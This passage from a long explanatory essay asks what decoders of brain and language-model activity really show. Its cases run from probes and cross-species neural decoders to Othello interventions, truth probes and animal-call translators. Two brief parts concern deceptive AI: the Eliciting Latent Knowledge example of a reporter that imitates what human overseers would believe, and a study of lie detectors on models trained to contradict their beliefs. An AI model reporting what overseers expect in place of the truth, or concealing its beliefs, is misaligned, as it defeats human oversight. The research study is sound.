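Roughly, the result is possible because a network usually gives different inputs different activations. An unrestricted map can therefore identify the input from the activations and compute the rest of the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models whose weights were still random on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do this, but flexible maps matched them perfectly to an algorithm that could.

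Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of whether to do this a dilemma. Researchers who restrict the maps assume that networks encode information linearly, which may be false, but without the restriction they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Even linear decoders are less constrained than they seem. In the worked example of representational similarity, a two-unit system's responses to a leopard, a lion, a log and a rock lie at the corners of a rectangle. There are 16 ways to answer "yes" or "no" to the four items. An unlimited decoder can produce all 16, and a linear decoder can produce 14. The linear decoder fails only when two diagonally opposite items, such as the leopard and the rock, must get one answer and the other two items must get the other.

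In 1965 Thomas Cover published a general formula for this count. If *d* channels record *n* items, and the points have no special alignment, the number of labellings that a linear decoder can produce is

2 × [ C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d) ],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 100 channels, a linear decoder can reproduce every possible labelling of 101 recordings, and half of all labellings of 202. Fitting the recordings used in training therefore shows nothing. All the evidence comes from new recordings, and how good it is depends on how new they are.

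### Random labels and simple decoders

Researchers had trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations, and concluded from the probes' high accuracy that the model represents grammar. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a check called a control task, which gives each word a random tag instead, so "leopard" might always count as a verb and "near" always as a noun. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to encode these tags. A probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags, which also lets it tag familiar words in new sentences.

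They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe gets 97% on real parts of speech and 93% on random tags, while a simpler probe gets 96% and 70%. The first probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points and the second's is 26, so we learn much less about the model from the first probe's accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes had poor selectivity on a language model called ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would have picked the first layer as the better representation of grammar.

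A control task for the macaque would assign each photograph to group A or group B at random. If the decoder learned these groups as easily as it learned to separate leopards from everything else, its success with leopards could come from memorising particular photographs. Testing it on leopard photographs that weren't in the training set would rule this out, but the decoder could still be relying on spots or yellow grass.

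Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but not everyone agrees that probes should be simple. Tiago Pimentel, later one of Sutter's co-authors, argued with colleagues in 2020 that researchers who want to know how much information a model contains should use the most accurate probe they can find. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If Z is the part of speech, h the activation and S the sentence,

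I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; S).

A perfect probe would do at least as well on the raw text as on the model. By this measure, processing can never add information, though it makes some information easier to extract. A simple probe therefore shows how easy a piece of information is to extract, which depends on what is extracting it.

This affects how we could justify preferring linear decoders. They can't easily fit random labels, which is a reason to trust the measurement, but it doesn't suggest that the brain reads its own signals linearly. Neurons can compute weighted sums, but a brain has many stages and could use several of them to extract information that a linear decoder can't extract in one step. Many features of language models seem to have linear codes, though this might not hold for every feature or model.

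The choice of decoder should therefore depend on what reads the state inside the system. In an artificial network, researchers know the weights of the next layer, so they can check whether that layer responds to the difference the decoder uses. For the macaque they mostly have to guess, so calling a linearly decodable state a representation is a hypothesis about the rest of the macaque's brain that the decoder's score doesn't test.

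### Monkey recordings and human handwriting

Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding in neuroscience with brain-computer interfaces, which let people with paralysis move a cursor or produce text through electrodes in the brain. Engineers who build these devices want the right text to appear, and don't need to care whether their decoder works the way the brain does. Some of their decoders are now trained on data from more than one species, which might suggest that the species share thoughts.

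Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, trained a decoder called POSSM on monkeys and then applied it to a person. The monkeys had electrodes in brain areas that control or sense movement, and they reached towards targets or through a maze. POSSM learned to predict the speed and direction of their hands. The training data covered 140 recording sessions and more than 150 million spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send.

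The person had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, and imagined writing single characters and drawing straight lines. No neuron in a monkey corresponds to a particular neuron in a person, so Ryoo and colleagues gave each of the person's recording channels a new set of numbers to describe it. They trained only these numbers at first, then trained the whole POSSM decoder on the person's recordings, with the intended characters as labels.

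They tried three designs for the part of POSSM that carries information forward in time. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (Mao, Krishna and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar test of MOJO, a training method that can also learn from recordings without labels. The table gives the percentage of characters and lines that each decoder identified correctly.

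| Decoder | Trained only on the person | Trained on monkeys first |
|---|---|---|
| POSSM, GRU design | 95.82 | 97.25 |
| POSSM, S4D design | 92.11 | 97.73 |
| POSSM, Mamba design | 92.95 | 97.61 |
| MOJO, GRU design | 95.34 | 97.73 |

Monkey recordings helped every time, and the designs that did worst without them gained the most. Comparing the best POSSM in each column gives an improvement of 1.9 points. MOJO's figures, which are averages over three training runs, show that the benefit persists with a different training method. They are not an independent replication, because all five of MOJO's authors had also worked on POSSM and the recordings appear to come from the same nine sessions with the same person.

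Speech decoding provides a test with two people. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes BIT, a system for people who can no longer speak intelligibly. The researchers first trained a network to fill in hidden stretches of brain recordings, which requires no labels. They used about 98 hours of recordings from people and 269 hours from monkeys doing movement tasks. They then trained the network to identify phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, from one person's recordings at a time.

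BIT is best known for getting only 10.22% of words wrong, compared with 24.69% for an earlier system that also went directly from brain activity to sentences. Most of this improvement came from using a different kind of network, a different language model and human recordings for training, and from combining ten versions of BIT, rather than from the monkey recordings. A single version got 15.67% of words wrong.

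To isolate the monkeys' contribution, we have to compare BIT trained on human recordings alone with BIT trained on both human and monkey recordings. The table gives the percentage of phonemes each version got wrong for two participants, T12 and T15. "No pretraining" means the network wasn't first trained to fill in hidden stretches.

| Task | No pretraining | Human recordings | Human and monkey recordings |
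|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, T12 | 17.26 | 15.95 | 14.39 |
| Attempted speech, T15 | 8.87 | 7.61 | 7.12 |
| Imagined speech, T12 | 25.01 | 19.63 | 18.08 |
| Imagined speech, T15 | 21.21 | 18.83 | 17.94 |

Adding the monkey recordings reduced the error by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Human recordings alone had reduced it by 1.3 to 5.4 points, with little more than a third as many hours of data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human recordings help more, probably because they come from tasks closer to speech. The comparison also doesn't show whether the added data had to come from monkeys. The combined version had almost four times as much data as the human-only version, and extra recordings of some other kind might have helped too.

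### What the monkeys contributed

None of the monkeys' tasks involved letters or speech, so in the handwriting experiments the decoder learned about letters only from the person's labelled recordings. It could still learn from the monkeys' recordings how activity in the motor cortex typically rises, falls and spreads while an arm moves. Some of the same patterns appear when a person imagines writing, so the decoder had less to learn from the person's small set of examples.

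Similarly, a program might get better at transcribing songs by practising on recordings of people humming. It would learn how voices slide between notes, so it would need fewer songs to learn the rest. But we wouldn't conclude from this that the people humming had the lyrics in mind.

Some of the benefit may be unrelated to movement. All of BIT's recordings came from the same type of electrode array, and Zhang and colleagues expected the training to make their network less sensitive to electrode placement and signal drift.

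Two further results show why better decoding is a poor measure of shared content. When Zhang and colleagues trained BIT on labelled speech from several people, it did significantly worse than when they trained it on one person. They suggest this is because people differ in how their neural activity relates to what they do. Mao and colleagues found that a model first trained on reaching monkeys learned faster to tell which picture a mouse was looking at. If helping a decoder were a sign of shared content, a person trying to speak would share more content with a reaching monkey than with another person trying to speak, and the monkey would also share content with the mouse.

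The monkey's activity and the person's might still both specify something simpler, such as a hand movement down and then to the right. A causal or functional theorist could count this as shared content if the activity's function in both species is to produce that movement. But the movement is part of a letter only for someone who knows an alphabet. Even the claim about movement would need more direct evidence, because the monkey recordings could help the decoder learn timing while the two species encode direction differently.

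### When the decoder can already write

Speech decoders raise a further problem, because many of them contain a language model. The version of BIT that got 14.39% of T12's phonemes wrong got only 6.35% of words wrong when connected to one. We would normally expect more errors in words than in phonemes, since one wrong sound can spoil a word. If words had four phonemes each and errors occurred independently, the share of wrong words would be

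1 − (1 − 0.1439)⁴ ≈ 0.46.

The assumptions are rough, and the two error rates come from different sets of sentences, but these problems are far too small to explain the gap. The language model must have corrected many errors. Its first stage used word-sequence statistics from 634 million sentences, and a larger model then chose among the candidate sentences. The device should make these corrections for someone who cannot speak, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to know what a brain state represents, because they come from other people's sentences.

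A 2023 decoder by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues made the method well known. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner, and the researchers trained a model to predict each person's brain activity from the words. The decoder then used a language model to generate possible continuations of the text, and kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched a new brain recording. The output often preserved the gist in different words. When a speaker in one story said she didn't have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive.

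In its simplest form, such a decoder combines two probabilities. If *w* is a word, *c* the text so far and *r* the brain's response, then

P(w | r, c) ∝ P(r | w) × P(w | c).

The brain supplies the evidence for the first factor on the right, and the language model supplies the second. (The formula assumes that the response depends on the word and not otherwise on the text so far.)

Suppose the text so far is "The monkeys screamed because they had seen a", and the language model gives "leopard" a probability of 0.9 and "lion" 0.1. The brain's response is three times as likely if the word is "lion" as it is if the word is "leopard". Multiplying gives 0.9 for "leopard" and 0.3 for "lion", and scaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The decoder prints "leopard", although the brain activity favoured "lion".

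We can measure what the signal added by comparing the probability of the correct word with and without it:

log₂ [ P(w | r, c) / P(w | c) ].

If the story had a lion in it, the brain signal raised the probability of the correct word from 0.1 to 0.25, contributing about 1.3 bits, even though the decoder printed the wrong word. If the story had a leopard, the decoder printed the correct word, but the signal had lowered that word's probability, contributing −0.26 bits. Whether the decoder prints the correct word therefore doesn't show whether the signal helped. Averaging this measure over many words gives the information that the signal adds to what the language model already had.

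Tang and colleagues accounted for this by comparing their decoder's output with text that the same language model produced without any brain data. The decoded text was closer to the real stories, so the recordings did contribute. Other researchers were less careful. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found that systems said to turn electrical signals from the scalp into sentences could score about as well on random noise as on real recordings. Part of the reason was that earlier tests had given the systems the correct preceding words as they predicted each new one.

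The 2023 decoder worked poorly on people it hadn't been trained on. In 2025 Tang and Huth trained a decoder on several people, then used about an hour of recordings from a new person to learn how that person's brain activity corresponded to the others'. Even when everyone watched silent films during these recordings, the decoder could recover the gist of spoken stories afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that different people's brains organise meanings alike, since the matching used no recordings of the new person hearing words. But the method relied on matching people at the same moments of the same films, and all of them had grown up with language, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a macaque watching those films.

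### Describing activations in English

The same question arises when one language model describes another's activations. The describing model was trained on a vast amount of text, so it can produce a plausible account from very few clues. For instance, if an activation encodes only that a story involves a leopard, a camp and night-time, the describing model might add that the campers are frightened. That could be true of the story even if the other model had not represented it.

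Scoring a description by whether it can rebuild the activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, gives some protection against invented details, since most of them won't help to rebuild it. But some can remain because they barely worsen the reconstruction. The invented king in one of their descriptions may be an example, with the theme coming from the activation and the name from what the describing model has learned such texts contain.

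In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues tested several earlier methods of this type. They found that a describing model could succeed on the usual benchmarks without access to the other model's activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge instead of the other model's.

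*Activation Oracles*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025), includes a better kind of test. The researchers trained a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about activations it received as input. They then applied the decoder to models that had learned new facts in further training, such as details of a person's life. The decoder could recover some of these facts even when they appeared nowhere in the text the other model was processing. The facts must have come from the activations, because the decoder could not have gotten them from the text or learned them beforehand.

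### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the underlying problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would then look normal, even though the system's internal states could contain the information that the diamond is gone.

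Its owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal states. They train it on cases in which people can work out the right answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- **The direct translator** finds what the system's states represent about the diamond and puts that into English.
- **The human simulator** uses those states to work out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

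The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training can't separate them. If people sometimes mislabel the examples, the human simulator will get a better score because it reproduces their mistakes. The reporters give different answers when the thief uses the picture, which is when the owners need the truth.

The decoder trained on the macaque could be either a direct translator or a human simulator. Its training labels record what people see in the photographs. A direct translator would report how the macaque's brain classifies the animal. A human simulator would use the macaque's visual cortex like a camera, work out what the photograph looked like and print what a person would call the animal. As long as the macaque classifies the training pictures as people do, both decoders will print "leopard" for the same ones.

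Limiting the decoder's complexity makes the human simulator less likely, because recognising a leopard from scratch takes many more steps than one weighted sum. This is probably the strongest argument for simple decoders. But Christiano and colleagues point out that if a system represents the world very differently from us, translating its states into English might be more complicated than imitating a person. A preference for simple decoders would then favour the simulator.

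### Telling the two apart

Researchers could find out how much of a printout comes from the decoder by changing one part of the experiment at a time. The table lists the main controls and what we would expect to see if the decoder, or something else the researchers supplied, had produced the result.

| Control | Expected result if the system isn't responsible |
|---|---|
| Give a language-model decoder recordings from the wrong moment, or noise | The text is just as accurate |
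| Give a decoder of the same complexity the raw pictures, or activations from an untrained network | It does as well as it does with the real system |
| Replace the labels with random ones | The decoder learns them as easily |
| Replace the monkey recordings with as many hours of unrelated ones | The improvement for the person is the same |
| Test on things that people and the system classify differently | The decoder gives the human answer |

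The first four controls can show that a decoder's success means less than it seems to. But a human simulator could pass the first three, because it needs a real signal, might work better from the cortex than from the raw picture, and would fail on random labels. Only the last control distinguishes it from a direct translator.

For the macaque, researchers would need pictures to which it responds differently from what human labels would predict. It might shrink from a picture of a dappled log as it does from a leopard, but ignore a cartoon leopard that people recognise easily. Researchers would train the decoder only on pictures that people and the macaque treat alike, then test it on the log and the cartoon. If the decoder printed "leopard" for the log but not for the cartoon, it would be following the macaque's classification, and if it did the reverse, it would be following the human one.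 The researchers would have to choose the decoder's complexity before seeing the results, because with enough freedom they could find a decoder that produced either result.

Researchers can set up such conflicts more easily in a language model. They could train it on stories about an invented, harmless animal that looks exactly like a leopard, and withhold these stories from the model that writes the descriptions. If the descriptions of a new story presented the animal as dangerous while the trained model's own answers treated it as harmless, the idea of danger would have come from the describing model.

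## Whether the system uses the content, and how specific it is

A decoder may accurately translate a state that has no effect on what the system does. The decoder's label may also be too narrow. For example, "leopard" is too narrow if a vervet monkey treats leopards and lions alike.

To test whether a system uses some content, researchers can change the internal state thought to carry it and see whether behaviour changes as they would expect. They can test how specific the content is by varying the situation and seeing which differences the system ignores.

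### An altered Othello board

A well-known early intervention used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of millions of games, each written as a list of squares. They never gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

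The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the network might have been working out the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

They then picked a disc in the middle of a game and adjusted the activations until the probe reported the opposite colour. The network went on to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions would have stayed the same if it had not used the state that the probe read. Judged against the altered board, they contained about 2.7 errors per position without the adjustment and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network was probably not just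 repeating games it had seen.

Linear probes did much worse, getting about a fifth of the squares wrong. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network had to predict moves for both sides, so it was useful to record whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. The first labels were the ones a person would naturally use to describe a board, but they fitted the network's states less well.

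A functional theorist can reasonably conclude that the network represents the board, since it uses the information and can get it wrong. But this doesn't show that the network shares a human player's thought about a black disc. The network uses information about discs only to work out which squares are legal, whereas a person also knows that a disc is a physical object and may want more of them. If farmers played a game with the same rules on dry and flooded fields, training on records of their games could produce exactly the same network.

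### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, intervened on much larger models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. To find these directions they first calculated

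J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h,

where h is the activation at one layer and h′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. J therefore estimates how a small change in h affects what the model is about to write. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects that are peculiar to one of them. An active direction shows that the model could readily mention a concept, even if it isn't about to.

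One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the model's middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. If s and a are the two directions, a simplified version of the change is

0.8s + 0.1a + everything else → 0.1s + 0.8a + everything else.

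The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Haiku and 70% with each of the other two models.

The swap might have inserted the answer directly if the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the models' layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the models identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

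Still, a state that meant only *thing with eight legs* would have passed the spider test. A better test is whether one swap changes the answers to several different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four questions for each category, and got the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

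These experiments directly test one standard of sameness, the role a thought plays in reasoning. If swapping in one state makes a model answer several questions as a person would answer them about China, that state shares part of the role of a person's thought about China, but only a small part, because a person could answer hundreds of such questions. The failures are hard to interpret because the direction might capture only part of the model's representation, or the model might reach the answer another way.

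In its basic form, the method also finds only concepts for which the model has a single token, usually a short word or part of one. If a model grouped animals in a way that no English word describes, Gurnee and colleagues would need another method to find the group.

### Spanish for some purposes

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

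The model must therefore have had some other state that carried information about the language and that the swap didn't change. People can similarly have one ability without a related one, as when a native speaker always uses the right tense but can't name it. The case is awkward for an interpretationist, because the model answers as if the passage were French but writes as if it were Spanish. It may be best to say that the model has no settled belief about the language after the swap.

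The experiments also measured how much of a decodable signal affects the answer. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for the unspoken step, then split each into a part made from the word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from reactivating the word part. So most of what the probe detected contributed little to the answer, as Ritchie and colleagues would have warned.

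### Diana monkeys and the second sound

Researchers can play a wild monkey one sound and see how that changes its reaction to another, though they can't edit its thoughts this precisely. Leopards and crowned eagles hunt Diana monkeys in West African forests, and the males have a different alarm call for each predator. Females answer a male's call with their own call for the same predator, which sounds different from his.

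The females might be responding to what the male's call is about or only to how it sounds. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, compares the second possibility to people cringing at nails on a chalkboard. Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999) tested this in *Conceptual semantics in a non-human primate* by playing monkeys two sounds with five minutes of silence between them. The table shows the three sequences that ended with a leopard's growls. Three others ended with an eagle's shrieks.

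| First sound | Second sound | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard's growls | Leopard's growls | Sound and predator |
| Male's leopard alarm | Leopard's growls | Predator only |
| Male's eagle alarm | Leopard's growls | Neither |

Monkeys that had already heard a leopard's growls called much less when they heard the growls again. They also called much less in response to the growls if they had first heard a male monkey's leopard alarm, although the alarm sounds nothing like a growl. After an eagle alarm, they responded strongly to the growls.

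We would expect this if the leopard alarm had already led the monkeys to expect a leopard. Suppose a monkey initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a leopard is nearby. A growl that makes the monkey certain of it provides log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits of information. If a male's leopard alarm has already raised the probability to 90%, the same growl provides only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. An eagle alarm leaves the probability at about 1%, so the growl still provides about 6.6 bits.

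If the monkeys had been responding only to sound, the growls should have had the same effect after either alarm. If they had merely been tired of calling, they should have responded weakly after both.

Zuberbühler (2000), in *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, repeated the test with the alarm calls of Campbell's monkeys, which often travel with Diana monkeys, and found similar results. The same expectation can therefore come from a growl, a male Diana monkey's call or the call of another monkey species, which makes a fixed reaction to one particular sound an even less likely explanation.

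### Leopard, ground predator or instruction

The 1999 experiment doesn't show whether the alarm means *leopard* or *ground predator*. A monkey that had only the broader category would also find the growls unsurprising after a leopard alarm, since both would indicate a ground predator. To separate the two, researchers could play the sound of a different big cat after a leopard alarm and after an eagle alarm. If the monkeys ignored it only after the leopard alarm, the broader reading would fit better. If they reacted strongly both times, they might have the narrower category, or the unfamiliar sound might have startled them.

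The experiment doesn't rule out an instruction either. For a vervet on the ground, the instruction might be *run up a tree*, but Diana monkeys would need one that suits an animal already in the trees. If the alarm and the growls both prompted the same escape, a monkey that had escaped after the alarm would have nothing left to do when it heard the growls.

*Referential labelling in Diana monkeys* provides evidence against some versions of this idea. In the study, a hidden speaker played predator sounds from near or far and from above or below. The monkeys' calls should have varied with distance if they conveyed how urgently to flee, and with elevation if they conveyed which way to flee. Instead, they varied with the kind of predator, so leopard sounds from above still prompted a leopard alarm. However, the monkeys would also call this way if they had one fixed routine for leopards, wherever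 the leopard was.

The two studies also differ in that one tested what listeners expect and the other tested what makes monkeys call. Arnold and Bar-On (2020) note that a call can carry information about an outside event, the caller's own state or both, and that we know little about how that state leads to the call. A caller might just feel a kind of fear that leopards cause, while its listeners learn to expect a leopard.

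To rule out that the alarm works as a single instruction, researchers would need to show that it leads to different sensible actions in different situations. A monkey feeding low down might climb, one already high up might stay put, and one that can see the leopard leaving might resume feeding. The France experiment provided the same kind of evidence, since one swap changed the answers to several questions.

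The woman and the Diana monkey may therefore share an expectation that some sort of predator is near. Stich and Beck would point out that "leopard" and "ground predator" may both fail to express exactly what the monkey expects.

### Truth and the word "not"

A probe's label can also be wrong about a language model. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations to distinguish true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", from false ones, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". The probes also worked on subjects they hadn't been trained on, which suggested that they had found how the model represents truth in general.

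In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on another model and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The table gives the percentage that the probes classified correctly, as a range over three layers of the model.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83 | 72–77 |
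| Denials, after training without any denials | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Denials, after training that included denials on the other subject | 53–60 | 57–63 |

The probes in the last row had also learned from the ordinary versions of the statements they were tested on, but they still did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but not in denials.

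A probe that knew nothing about denials should have got about half of them right, so it is surprising that some did worse. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is universal*, worked with a model of activations that can explain this. Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a denial. Then, apart from an average for each subject,

activation = τg + τpq.

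The direction g tracks truth, while q tracks truth with the sign reversed for denials. For example, let g be (1, 0) and q be (0, 2). A probe trained only on ordinary statements would use both coordinates, because both separate true from false. The table compares its scores with those of a probe that uses only g. A positive score means "true".

| Statement | Activation | Score from g + q | Score from g alone |
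|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets both denials wrong. The second number is positive whenever the sentence mentions Paris and France, with or without "not", so it tracks whether the city and country belong together. Statements without "not" can't reveal the mistake, because they are true exactly when the city and country belong together.

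Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its denial. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training tries to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every ordinary statement and 0.03 to every denial scores 0.0009, which is almost perfect, even though it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Many of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did roughly this, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

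Better data might prevent that error, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency can never be enough. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, also equals 1. A probe could therefore pass the consistency test by tracking whether statements are both true and commonly believed, rather than whether they are true.

### Standards for belief

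In response to these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded states are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they fit together logically, cover combinations of statements, and stay the same when only the wording changes.
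- **Uniformity:** the same decoding rule works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model uses the state in deciding what to output.

Each requirement comes in degrees, and none is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy, and Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence. Both methods failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 paper illustrates why use matters with the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor forecasts accurately by reversing his uncle's advice. All his information comes from the uncle, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle acts on his own predictions.

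Herrmann and Levinstein compare accuracy to the principle of charity. They note that Lewis would require only that a belief be reasonable given the believer's evidence, but they choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. Accuracy is a sensible standard for a model trained on ordinary text, but it would be a poor one for a system that had learned mostly from false reports, since its beliefs could be coherent and guide everything it did but still be inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this possibility and suggest that reasonableness might then be the better standard.

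These requirements help establish that a model believes something, but they are less useful for determining exactly what it believes. A model might meet all four for "a leopard is near" and still use "leopard" for any spotted cat. To find out, researchers would have to test it with different kinds of spotted cat.

### What later probes achieve

Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy on simple statements by separating g from q. *Social Priors* (2026) reports similar success with a direction learned from statements about cities, translations and denials of both. In 15 related models, the direction typically ranked a random true statement above a random false one 96% of the time. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements passed, typically only half of the true ones did. The direction is much more useful for comparing groups of statements than for establishing that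 a particular statement is true.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes caused the earlier failures, and proposes that success with denials depends more on the language model than on the probe. A stronger model may combine "not" with the rest of the sentence more consistently.

A model may not use content that a probe can decode perfectly. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models, which were trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. Probes could tell every true denial about cities and countries from every false one, but the models' answers did not reflect this. The gap between a model's answers to true and false denials, measured in standard deviations, was 0.80 for one model and −0.88 for the other, which tended to rate false denials above true ones. If the scores follow bell curves, the first model would rank a random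 true denial above a random false one about 71% of the time, and the second would do so about 27% of the time.

After further training on example answers, both models answered well. The probes were perfect before and after the training, so a researcher who looked only at them would have seen no change. The models contained the information all along, but their answers didn't reliably depend on it before the training.

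Interventions provide some evidence that models use this content. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that changing a model's internal estimate of one sentence's truth also changed its estimate for a sentence that followed from it. But irrelevant sentences often changed the probes' readings of these estimates too, which counts against the estimates being coherent.

Detecting a belief that a model conceals is harder still. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, the probes and a method based on the probabilities of the models' answers did much worse. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the models'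 beliefs.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Anyone translating animal calls has even less to check against, since the animals can't answer questions about truth. ScienceAlert describes the Doctor Dolittle challenge, a test for such translators that the neurobiologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi proposed in 2023. To pass, a program must communicate with an animal in the animal's own signals, without teaching it new ones. The Week's *When and how could humans talk to animals?* adds that the program must do this in a variety of contexts, and that the animal must respond measurably as if to a member of its own species.

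Yovel and Rechavi see three main obstacles:

- AI can generate new calls, but it is hard to know what situation a call belongs to, and people's guesses reflect how people perceive the world.
- Researchers have to confirm those guesses by measuring the animals' responses, and it is easy for an algorithm to find patterns that mean nothing to the animals.
- Animals communicate mostly about a few matters, such as danger and courtship, so they may have no signals for the things people want to discuss.

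Engineers have come close with honeybees, which dance to show other bees where food is. A robot that imitates the dance has sent some bees towards a chosen place. The robot uses the bees' own signal and gets a measurable response, but only in one context.

Even a program that met the challenge might not understand what it was communicating. A hunter with a duck call can make ducks respond as they would to another duck without knowing what the call means to them. Requiring the program to communicate in several contexts makes this less likely, because producing the right call in many situations is harder by imitation alone. But a program could still learn which calls go with which situations and responses without being able to translate any of them.

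### The shuffle test

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, ask whether we could evaluate a translator without getting any response from the animals. Their test, ShufflEval, relies on the fact that the order of a conversation usually matters. The translator works on each animal's turn separately, without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled. For a conversation with k turns, the score is

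(number of shuffled orders that make less sense than the original) / (k! − 1).

Here k! is the number of possible orders of k turns, so six turns can be shuffled into 719 new orders. A translator that ignores the calls and invents unrelated sentences should score about 0.5, because no order of its sentences makes more sense than another.

A correct translation can also score about 0.5. If cows repeatedly tell each other "I'm here. Where are you?", shuffling the turns makes little difference. Paradise and colleagues therefore treat only a higher score as evidence about the translator and expect the test to work best on complex communication.

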